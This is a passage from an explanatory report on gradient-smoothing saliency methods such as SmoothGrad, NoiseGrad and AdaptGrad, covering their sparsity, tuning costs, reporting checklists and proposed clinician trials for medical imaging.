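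It is less clear that the maps are better. The main numerical result is for sparseness, which is higher when a map concentrates importance in fewer pixels.

| Map | VGG16 | InceptionV3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad came first on all three networks, but on ResNet50 it beat the plain gradient by only 0.003. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such measures assess explanations only indirectly. They did not remove pixels or otherwise test whether AdaptGrad's maps predict the network's behaviour better. They also set SmoothGrad's noise at 20 percent, and a lower setting might have narrowed its gap with AdaptGrad.

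The rule could cause trouble on X-rays because it adds no noise to a black pixel. Suppose a network's fracture score starts to fall once a black crack becomes brighter than 0.1. Both the plain gradient and AdaptGrad give the crack a saliency of 0. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 brightens the crack past 0.1 in about 16 percent of its noisy copies, so it gives the crack a nonzero saliency. Brightening the crack to 0.2 would be a valid change, but Gaussian noise is symmetric, so it would push the pixel below black just as often. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

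The user still has to choose c, the number of copies and the valid range. Zhou and colleagues concede that the choice of c is "empirical". Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 cuts every pixel's noise by 36 percent. The range matters even more on some scans. If a metal implant widens the range from 1,000 to 3,000, as in the earlier example, the σ for tissue with a value of 900 rises from 45 to about 400.

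### NoiseGrad

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network's weights instead of the image. Their rule sets the noise by how much it damages the network's accuracy:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled images.
2. Multiply each weight by a random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1, and measure the accuracy again.
3. Increase the spread of the random numbers until the network has lost about 5 percent of its advantage over guessing.
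4. Make gradient maps from several networks with this much noise in their weights, and average the maps.

The loss in the third step is

relative drop = 1 − (accuracy with noise − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For a ten-class network with 90 percent accuracy, chance is 10 percent, so the rule allows accuracy to fall to 86 percent. With two equally common classes, chance is 50 percent, and the limit is 88 percent.

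Bykov and colleagues also combined NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad in a method called FusionGrad. It halves both noise levels and runs each of ten noisy images through each of ten altered networks, which makes 100 gradients per map. They compared the methods on 256 images of handwritten digits placed on photographs. They spread the backgrounds evenly across the digits, so only the digit could reveal the right answer.

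| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to input changes (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

The averaged maps located the digit better and changed less under small changes to the image, but the plain gradient's maps were the sparsest. The gains in faithfulness, 0.005 for SmoothGrad and 0.028 for FusionGrad, were small compared with the variation of about 0.15 between images. In a separate comparison of six networks, SmoothGrad's localisation score on VGG16 was 0.963, slightly below the plain gradient's 0.967.

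NoiseGrad's rule has the advantage of using accuracy, which is easy to measure and doesn't depend on how the map looks. But Bykov and colleagues chose the 5 percent figure based on experiments. The rule measures how much damage the network can tolerate, which may not interest a clinician. The resulting map also describes an average of damaged networks that nobody has deployed.

The user has to supply labelled images and decide how many altered networks to average. Bykov and colleagues recommend using accuracy to measure damage to the network when classes are balanced, but classes in disease data rarely are. If 1 percent of patients are ill, a network that calls everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate, so a hospital would need a different measure. NoiseGrad also takes more computing than SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels.

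Murphy and Shrestha use a related rule in one variant of their saliency method, which gradually reduces the noise around an image. For each image, the variant stops at the highest noise level that keeps the average class score at 95 percent or more of its original value. Someone could set SmoothGrad's σ the same way, but the rule doesn't always limit σ. In the two-pixel classifier, noise raises the average score, so the rule would allow any σ.

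### What the search costs

Suppose a hospital wants to compare five noise levels on 500 validation images, with up to 200 noisy copies of each image. That takes

500 × 5 × 200 = 500,000 gradients

Boggust and colleagues measured a speed of a hundredth of a second per gradient. At that speed, the job takes about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, while plain gradients for the same images take 5 seconds. The hospital can test smaller sample sizes without computing more gradients, because averaging the gradients from the first 50 of the 200 copies gives a 50-copy map. If the program saves running averages at 25, 50, 100 and 200 copies, the maps take up about 6 gigabytes, compared with about 300 for saving every gradient.

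Scoring the maps can take longer than making them. A deletion test with 100 steps on all 10,000 saved maps needs a million more runs of the network, or up to 2.8 hours if each takes as long as a gradient. The remove-and-retrain benchmark takes far longer, because testing five noise levels at a single removal percentage, with five repeats, means training 25 networks. Before that training began, making 50-copy maps for 100,000 training scans at all five levels would take almost three days.

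This problem is severe for researchers who trace predictions back to individual training examples. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that most of these attribution methods were sensitive to certain settings and that the best values differed between datasets and models. The field's standard tests can require retraining a model hundreds or thousands of times, which makes ordinary tuning impractical, so they developed a way to choose one important setting without retraining. SmoothGrad takes less computation to tune, but its users agree less about what to measure.

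Expert time is likely to be a larger expense. If a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each of 2,500 maps, one for each combination of image and noise level, the review takes about 21 hours. Checking whether a second radiologist agrees doubles that time. Someone also has to choose the target, prepare the planted cues and decide what to do when the measures conflict.

The hospital should then repeat at least part of this work when the scanner, the patient population or the model changes. A new scanner can alter the range and noise of the images, and a retrained network has different gradients. Repeating all of it for four model updates a year would take the radiologist 84 hours instead of 21. The hospital would also need to test whether the plain gradient's maps are useful for the task, but there is only one version to test each time.

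### A procedure for those who tune

A team that decides to use SmoothGrad can limit the damage from a bad choice by settling as much as possible before anyone sees the maps:

1. Write down what the map is for and what size of brightness change matters, then list the noise levels to try and the rule for choosing between them.
2. Tune on one group of patients, and test the chosen setting on another group and on scans with planted cues.
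3. Choose n from the scatter between copies, and fix σ, n and the seed before looking at the cases the maps will help to decide.
4. Make maps at half and double the chosen σ, and keep the plain gradient beside them.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the scanner, the population or the model.

For the first step, one defensible way to set σ is to estimate the scanner's noise from repeated scans. A hospital can scan the same test object twice, subtract one image from the other, and divide the standard deviation of the differences by √2. A SmoothGrad map with this σ shows how the model responds on average across scans that differ only by that noise. SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each pixel, which resembles scanner noise more than it resembles a change in anatomy. The measured σ may be far below 10 percent of the range, in which case the map could be close to the plain gradient and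 the hospital might decide that smoothing isn't worth the effort.

Clinicians don't need to spend time comparing all the comparison maps from the fourth step. The software could show one map and flag any highlighted region that disappears at a neighbouring setting. Clinicians shouldn't use a flagged region to support a diagnosis.

Whoever publishes or sells the maps should report the settings too. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency methods, which they describe as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Their worked examples cover other methods. For SmoothGrad on an invented X-ray classifier, the most relevant entries might look like this:

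| Checklist item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| R1, model and output | Pneumonia network, version 3.2; class score before conversion to a probability |
| R2, features and display | Single pixels; signed average, shown as absolute values and capped at the 99th percentile |
| R4, noise distribution | Independent Gaussian noise; σ = 0.1 for pixels from 0 to 1, or 10% of the range |
| R7, sampling | 200 copies; seed 17; typical error 3% of the map's highest value |
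| R8, sanity check | Similarity to maps from a network with random weights |
| R9, faithfulness and stability | Infidelity for changes of 0.1; largest change in the map within a stated distance |
| R10, known weaknesses | Does not show the effect of changing many neighbouring pixels together |

The units in R4 are easy to leave out. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports 64 copies and a σ of 0.15 "in normalized input space", so the σ applies to pixels after preprocessing. Readers also need to know which preprocessing was used, because the same σ can be 15 percent of the input range or only about 3 percent.

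The checklist has no item for how the developer chose the settings. A developer could produce many maps, keep only the most convincing one, and still fill in all ten items truthfully. A SmoothGrad report should therefore also list every setting the developer tried, the target used to choose between them, and the date the choice became final.

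## Whether cleaner maps help people in high-stakes work

A hospital that has tuned SmoothGrad still needs to know whether clinicians find the maps easier to read and make better decisions with them. Researchers have tested the maps themselves far more often than their effect on decisions, and even whether SmoothGrad makes maps simpler depends on how researchers measure simplicity.

### Measuring minimality

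Boggust and colleagues describe two kinds of test for minimality. The simpler one divides the highest value in a map by the average value. An evenly grey map has a ratio of 1, and a map with a few bright spots on a dark background has a much higher ratio. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) introduced this ratio in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*. They first rescaled each map so that its values ran from 0 to 1. They measured ratios from about 2 to 16 on photographs of birds, but did not test the plain gradient or SmoothGrad.

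The other test uses the model as well as the map. The tester removes a highlighted feature and checks whether the model's confidence stays above a chosen threshold. If it does, the feature was unnecessary and the map was not minimal. Suppose a map highlights three areas of an X-ray, and a network given only those areas is 95 percent confident of pneumonia. Removing only the first, second or third area lowers its confidence to 45, 60 or 85 percent, respectively. With a threshold of 80 percent, the third area is unnecessary, so a minimal map would show only the other two.

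This test can penalise a map for being complete. If a patient has two patches of pneumonia and the network would recognise the disease from either, a map that highlights both patches fails the test, although a radiologist would want to see both.

Most comparisons of the plain gradient with SmoothGrad use a third measure, the Gini index, which economists also use for inequality of income. *Smaller is Better* (2025) gives a version for saliency maps. The d values are sorted from smallest to largest, with φ₍ₖ₎ as the k-th smallest, and then

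G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (φ₍ₖ₎ / sum of all values) · (d − k + 0.5) / d

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the index to absolute values, so the sign of a gradient makes no difference. The index is 0 when all d pixels have the same absolute value and 1 − 1/d when only one pixel has a nonzero value, which is almost 1 for a large image.

Gini scores in the middle of the scale are easy to misread because the index for random noise is already well above 0. A map of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero has a Gini index of about 0.41 once the minus signs are dropped. The index stays the same if every value in the map halves because, like the ratio, it measures only how unevenly the values are spread. It doesn't test whether the bright pixels were necessary to the prediction.

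### Less scatter without fewer pixels

Smoothing can tidy a map without making it sparse, as an invented example with eight pixels shows. Each pixel has its own ReLU in the network, and its gradient is zero when that ReLU is off. When the ReLU is on, the gradient is 4 for the two pixels on a tumour and 2 for the six on healthy tissue. Four of the eight ReLUs happen to be on in the original image, while each is on in half of the noisy copies.

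| | Tumour pixels | Other pixels | Highest ÷ mean | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 3.2 | 0.575 |
| SmoothGrad, many copies | 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 0.15 |

The SmoothGrad map ranks both tumour pixels first, while the plain gradient missed one. It also removes the scatter among the healthy pixels. But every pixel now has a value above zero, so the map is much less sparse on both measures.

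Rescaling the maps as Gomez and colleagues do reverses the result. The lowest value in the SmoothGrad map is 1, and subtracting it leaves only the two tumour pixels. The ratio rises to 4, higher than the plain gradient's 3.2, and the Gini index rises to 0.75. A program that shows the lowest value as black would also show two bright pixels on a black background. A real map usually has some values near zero, so subtracting the minimum changes it less, but software can still hide a faint background by starting the colour scale higher. The map may then look clean on screen even though the Gini index of its underlying values is low.

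This helps explain how SmoothGrad got its reputation. Smilkov and colleagues compared the methods by eye and judged them on visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. SmoothGrad does well on that criterion in the eight-pixel example, even though its map is less sparse.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* also looked at whether a map distinguishes between two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog. It made a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects better than the other methods. Telling objects apart could matter more than tidiness to a radiologist whose patient has two diseases, but the paper also judged this by eye.

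### Published sparsity scores

SmoothGrad mostly scored worse than the plain gradient on the measures tested. Its maps were less sparse in the experiments by Bykov and colleagues and in the AdaptGrad experiments, both described earlier.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with three ImageNet networks. The plain gradient had an index of 0.559 and SmoothGrad 0.520. The shape of the noise made little difference. When they replaced SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise with four other kinds, the index stayed between 0.508 and 0.520.

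The amount of noise may have made more of a difference. They set σ so that 90 or 95 percent of the noise stays within the distance from the average pixel value to the highest. For ordinary photographs, σ is then roughly 30 percent of the pixel range, well above the 2017 advice. The AdaptGrad experiments used 20 percent and found a smaller drop in sparseness. But the two sets of experiments used partly different networks, so this only hints that more noise makes a map less sparse.

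Smoothing had a more mixed effect on other methods. In the AdaptGrad experiments, Zhou and colleagues added SmoothGrad's averaging to five kinds of map on three networks. The Gini index fell in 11 of the 15 cases and rose in the other four. The largest rise, from 0.708 to 0.756, was for integrated gradients with a white baseline on InceptionV3.

One likely reason for the falls is that averaging reduces extreme values. A few very bright pixels raise the index of a plain gradient map, but if those peaks occur in different places in different noisy copies, averaging spreads them out. The background then looks more like bell-curve noise, whose index is only 0.41. The index rises only if the object's pixels stand out enough to offset this, as the ten steady amino acids did in the earlier invented protein map.

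SmoothGrad improved localisation but reduced sparsity. In the *Axiomatization* experiments, the localisation score rose from 0.641 to 0.704, and Bykov and colleagues also measured a rise. Because sparsity fell, Boggust and colleagues' statement that SmoothGrad can increase minimality is too optimistic as a general expectation. A user is more likely to get a map that puts more of its highest values on the object but gives some saliency to more pixels.

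It is also uncertain whether people need sparse maps. *Smaller is Better* says that higher sparsity makes explanations easier to understand and more human-friendly. Gomez and colleagues more cautiously note that establishing how much sparsity matters would require an experiment with users.

### Sparsified SmoothGrad

A user who wants a sparse map can change the formula. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proposed a version called sparsified SmoothGrad:

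1. Add noise to the image and compute the absolute gradient, as usual.
2. Give the highest-ranked share τ of the values a score of 1, and all the others 0.
3. Repeat with new noise, and average the scores.

Each pixel's value is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top, so 0.7 means it did so in 70 percent of the copies. This is easier to explain to a clinician than an average gradient, but it doesn't show how strongly the score responds to the pixel or in which direction.

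The final map is sparse only to the extent that the noisy copies agree on which pixels rank highest. With τ = 0.1, every copy contributes the same number of ones, so the average value in the map is exactly 0.1. If the same pixels rank highest in every copy, the map has a ratio of 10 and a Gini index of 0.9. If the top pixels change completely at random, every pixel ends up near 0.1 and the index is close to 0. In the eight-pixel example, keeping the top two pixels of each copy raises the Gini index from 0.15 to about 0.25, still less than half of the plain gradient's 0.575.

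Levine and colleagues had a different aim, which was to protect maps from an attacker who alters an image slightly so that the prediction stays the same but the map changes. They prove that a pixel with value z in the smoothed map stays ahead of every pixel whose value is at most

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve and ρ is the length of the attacker's change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel that scores 0.8 is guaranteed to keep a higher score than any pixel that scores 0.67 or less.

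That figure assumes unlimited copies. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a 95 percent guarantee, using 50 copies adds a possible error of 0.395 to every value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to remove the guarantee. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which cut the error to 0.031. The pixel that scores 0.8 is then guaranteed to stay ranked above any that scores 0.60 or less. At a hundredth of a second per gradient, each map would take about 80 seconds.

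The protection also covers only very small changes to the image. A ρ of 0.03, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about a fiftieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Under stronger attacks on small photographs, a relaxed version of the method held up better than SmoothGrad and about as well as squared SmoothGrad, but this result is experimental and carries no guarantee.

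Levine and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which is meant to protect a network's predictions, on handwritten digits. When an attack targeted the saliency map, the adversarially trained network's map kept 58.5 percent of its top quarter of pixels, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary network. These figures suggest that robust networks' maps, which are steady under random noise, may not be steady under a deliberate attack.

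The evidence that the sparsified maps are readable is a set of example pictures in which they look about as good as SmoothGrad's. A hospital that adopted the method for its readability would have to choose τ as well as σ and n.

### Brightness that matches importance

The radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed did not mind noise but rated perceptual correspondence as essential. A map has this attribute if what a person sees in it reflects how important each feature is, without misleading visual artefacts. Two other participants called it essential, three thought it nice to have, and three thought it unimportant.

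To test part of this, Gomez and colleagues measure whether a map is calibrated, meaning that a pixel with twice the saliency of another also has twice the effect on the class score. They cover one area of the image after another and measure how closely each drop in the score correlates with the saliency of the area just covered. In a second version, they start with a blurred image and reveal the areas in turn. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 when they covered areas and were close to zero when they revealed them. At least for the methods they tested, a spot that is twice as bright doesn't necessarily matter twice as much.

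The result can depend on how the tester changes the image, as with the two-pixel classifier, S = 2·x₁ + 6·max(0, x₂ − 0.5), when the pixels have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.45.

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score when the pixel turns black | 1.6 | 0 |
| Rise in the score when the pixel brightens by 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 2 | 1.85 |
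| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 2 | 2.41 |

If the tester blacks out pixels, the plain gradient is perfectly calibrated and both SmoothGrad maps exaggerate the second pixel. If the tester brightens them, the second pixel has twice the effect of the first. SmoothGrad at σ = 0.2 comes closest to that ratio but still understates it. Someone choosing between the methods for a clinic should therefore decide which change better matches the clinical question, such as removing a lesion or slightly changing its brightness.

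The cap that display software puts on extreme values can also spoil the calibration of either map.

### Tests on medical images

Most of the scores so far come from photographs, and medical tests are less encouraging. According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Arun and colleagues tested in 2021 whether various methods gave consistent maps on medical images, both between networks of the same design and between different designs, and most failed. This fits the large differences between retrained networks on photographs, and it matters to a hospital whose supplier updates its model. But this result describes the methods as a group, so it gives no reason to prefer either the plain gradient or SmoothGrad over the other.

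Many tests on medical images compare a saliency map with a doctor's outline of the disease. Boggust and colleagues warn against this unless the tester knows that the model relies on the outlined area, because an accurate map of a model that relied on something else would score badly. SmoothGrad's localisation gains are reassuring for the images of digits on photographs, where the background gave no clue to the answer, but they are harder to interpret for hospital scans, where unexpected clues are common.

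The multiple sclerosis study by Spagnolo and colleagues shows what a smoothed map can add in medicine and what it might hide. Their network found 3,050 lesions, missed 789 and raised 1,818 false alarms, which made up 37 percent of the regions it marked. A reliable way to recognise the false alarms would save clinicians a lot of work.

The difference in peak saliency between real lesions and false alarms, noted earlier, is statistically clear but may be too small to be useful. If the hospital rechecked every marked region with a value below 2.00, the median for real lesions, it would recheck over 2,400 of the 4,868 marked regions, including more than half of the false alarms and about 1,525 real lesions. This use also doesn't require a clean map, since a computer can compare the values without anyone looking at it.

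The pattern in the maps was more informative. On the type of scan in which lesions look bright, saliency was positive inside a lesion and negative in the tissue around it, meaning that brightening the lesion raised the network's score and brightening the surrounding tissue lowered it. Spagnolo and colleagues then tested the network with artificial lesions. The network did not detect a lesion placed on a plain black background, and it needed about 7 millimetres of surrounding tissue to detect one.

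A simpler map could have hidden this. If the software had shown only the brightest pixels or only the positive values, a clinician would have seen a neat highlight on the lesion and might have concluded that the network ignored everything else. Absolute values would have kept the surrounding tissue but merged it with the lesion into one larger spot. The signed map, with its untidy border, gives the best idea of what the network uses.

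To get usable measurements, Spagnolo and colleagues also had to change how they combined the gradients. A lesion contains many output points, each with its own map, and averaging those maps gives large lesions systematically lower values. They instead took the largest value at each position and kept its sign. A hospital that uses saliency as a measurement therefore has to choose how to combine the maps as well as how much noise to add.

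### Liking, trusting and deciding

Better maps are useful in high-stakes work only if they help people do that work better. Researchers can test whether people like a map, whether it makes them trust the model, or whether it improves their decisions, but a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

The 65 graduate students described earlier preferred cleaner maps and reported more trust in the classifications that came with them, but none of the maps they rated were made with SmoothGrad.

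Other experiments test understanding. In one described by Gomez and colleagues, researchers cover the most salient parts of an image and ask people to recognise the object. If people fail, the map has marked the parts they need, though the network may rely on something else. In another design, people try to predict the network's output. This is a better test of an explanation, because someone who can predict when a model will fail has learned something useful about it. However, predicting a network's output is easier to study than deciding whether to operate on a patient.

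The study of 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier, in which SmoothGrad maps did not improve accuracy, comes closest to a clinical decision. A study this small could easily miss a small benefit, but it gives a hospital no reason to expect a large one. It also doesn't show that plain gradient maps would have done better.

A map can increase trust and still make some decisions worse. The table shows invented results for 1,000 scans, where an AI gives the right yes-or-no answer on 900 of them.

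| | With plain gradient maps | With SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician agrees | 855 | 882 |
| AI right, clinician overrules it | 45 | 18 |
| AI wrong, clinician agrees | 60 | 80 |
| AI wrong, clinician overrules it | 40 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 895 | 902 |

With SmoothGrad, clinicians catch only half as many of the AI's mistakes as they do with the plain gradient, although their accuracy rises slightly. They also agree with the AI on 96.2 percent of scans instead of 91.5 percent, which would count as a clear success in a study of trust. SmoothGrad prevents 27 errors in which clinicians overrule a right answer from the AI, but causes 20 in which they accept a wrong one. The plain gradient is better for the hospital if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.35 times as much harm as overruling a right one.

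No real data support these numbers, and the effect could go the other way. A noisy map might make clinicians distrust good advice, or a SmoothGrad map might reveal that the network was looking at the wrong organ. The example shows why a study should report decisions separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies gave clinicians plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps of the same scans and compared their decisions. The case for either method in a clinic therefore rests on how the maps behave, on what people say they prefer, and on reasoning about how they might use them. A trial could test the question directly:

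1. Collect scans with confirmed diagnoses, including many on which the AI is wrong, and fix SmoothGrad's settings before the trial starts.
2. Assign each reading at random to the AI's prediction alone, the prediction with a plain gradient map, the prediction with a SmoothGrad map, or the prediction with a map from a network with random weights.
3. Record each clinician's decision, confidence and time.
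4. Compare the groups separately for right and wrong predictions.

The map from a network with random weights serves as a placebo. It contains nothing learned about the disease, so if clinicians accept the AI's advice more often with it, the mere presence of a heatmap is influencing them. Clinicians would have to do better with SmoothGrad maps than with this one to show that the content of SmoothGrad maps helps.

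Such a trial would need more readings than many hospitals could provide. If clinicians caught 40 percent of the AI's mistakes with one kind of map and 50 percent with the other, the trial would need about 385 readings with each kind, all of scans the AI got wrong. That would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 35 clinicians, each would read 11 such scans with each kind of map, which is manageable. In practice they would need somewhat more, because readings by the same person tend to be similar.

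If the AI is wrong on only 10 percent of scans, a trial in ordinary practice would need about 3,850 readings per group to include 385 mistakes. Adding more mistakes would shorten the trial, but clinicians may notice that the AI is often wrong and trust it less than usual. A trial that compared only overall accuracy would need about 29,000 readings per group to detect the difference between 89.5 and 90.2 percent in the invented example.

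Researchers could run an easier test with developers who look for faults in models, using the planted cues described earlier. They would give some developers plain gradient maps and others SmoothGrad maps of a network that relies on a hidden mark, then count how many in each group found the mark within an hour. The researchers would know the answer in advance, and no patient would be at risk. The result would apply to debugging but not to reading a single patient's scan.
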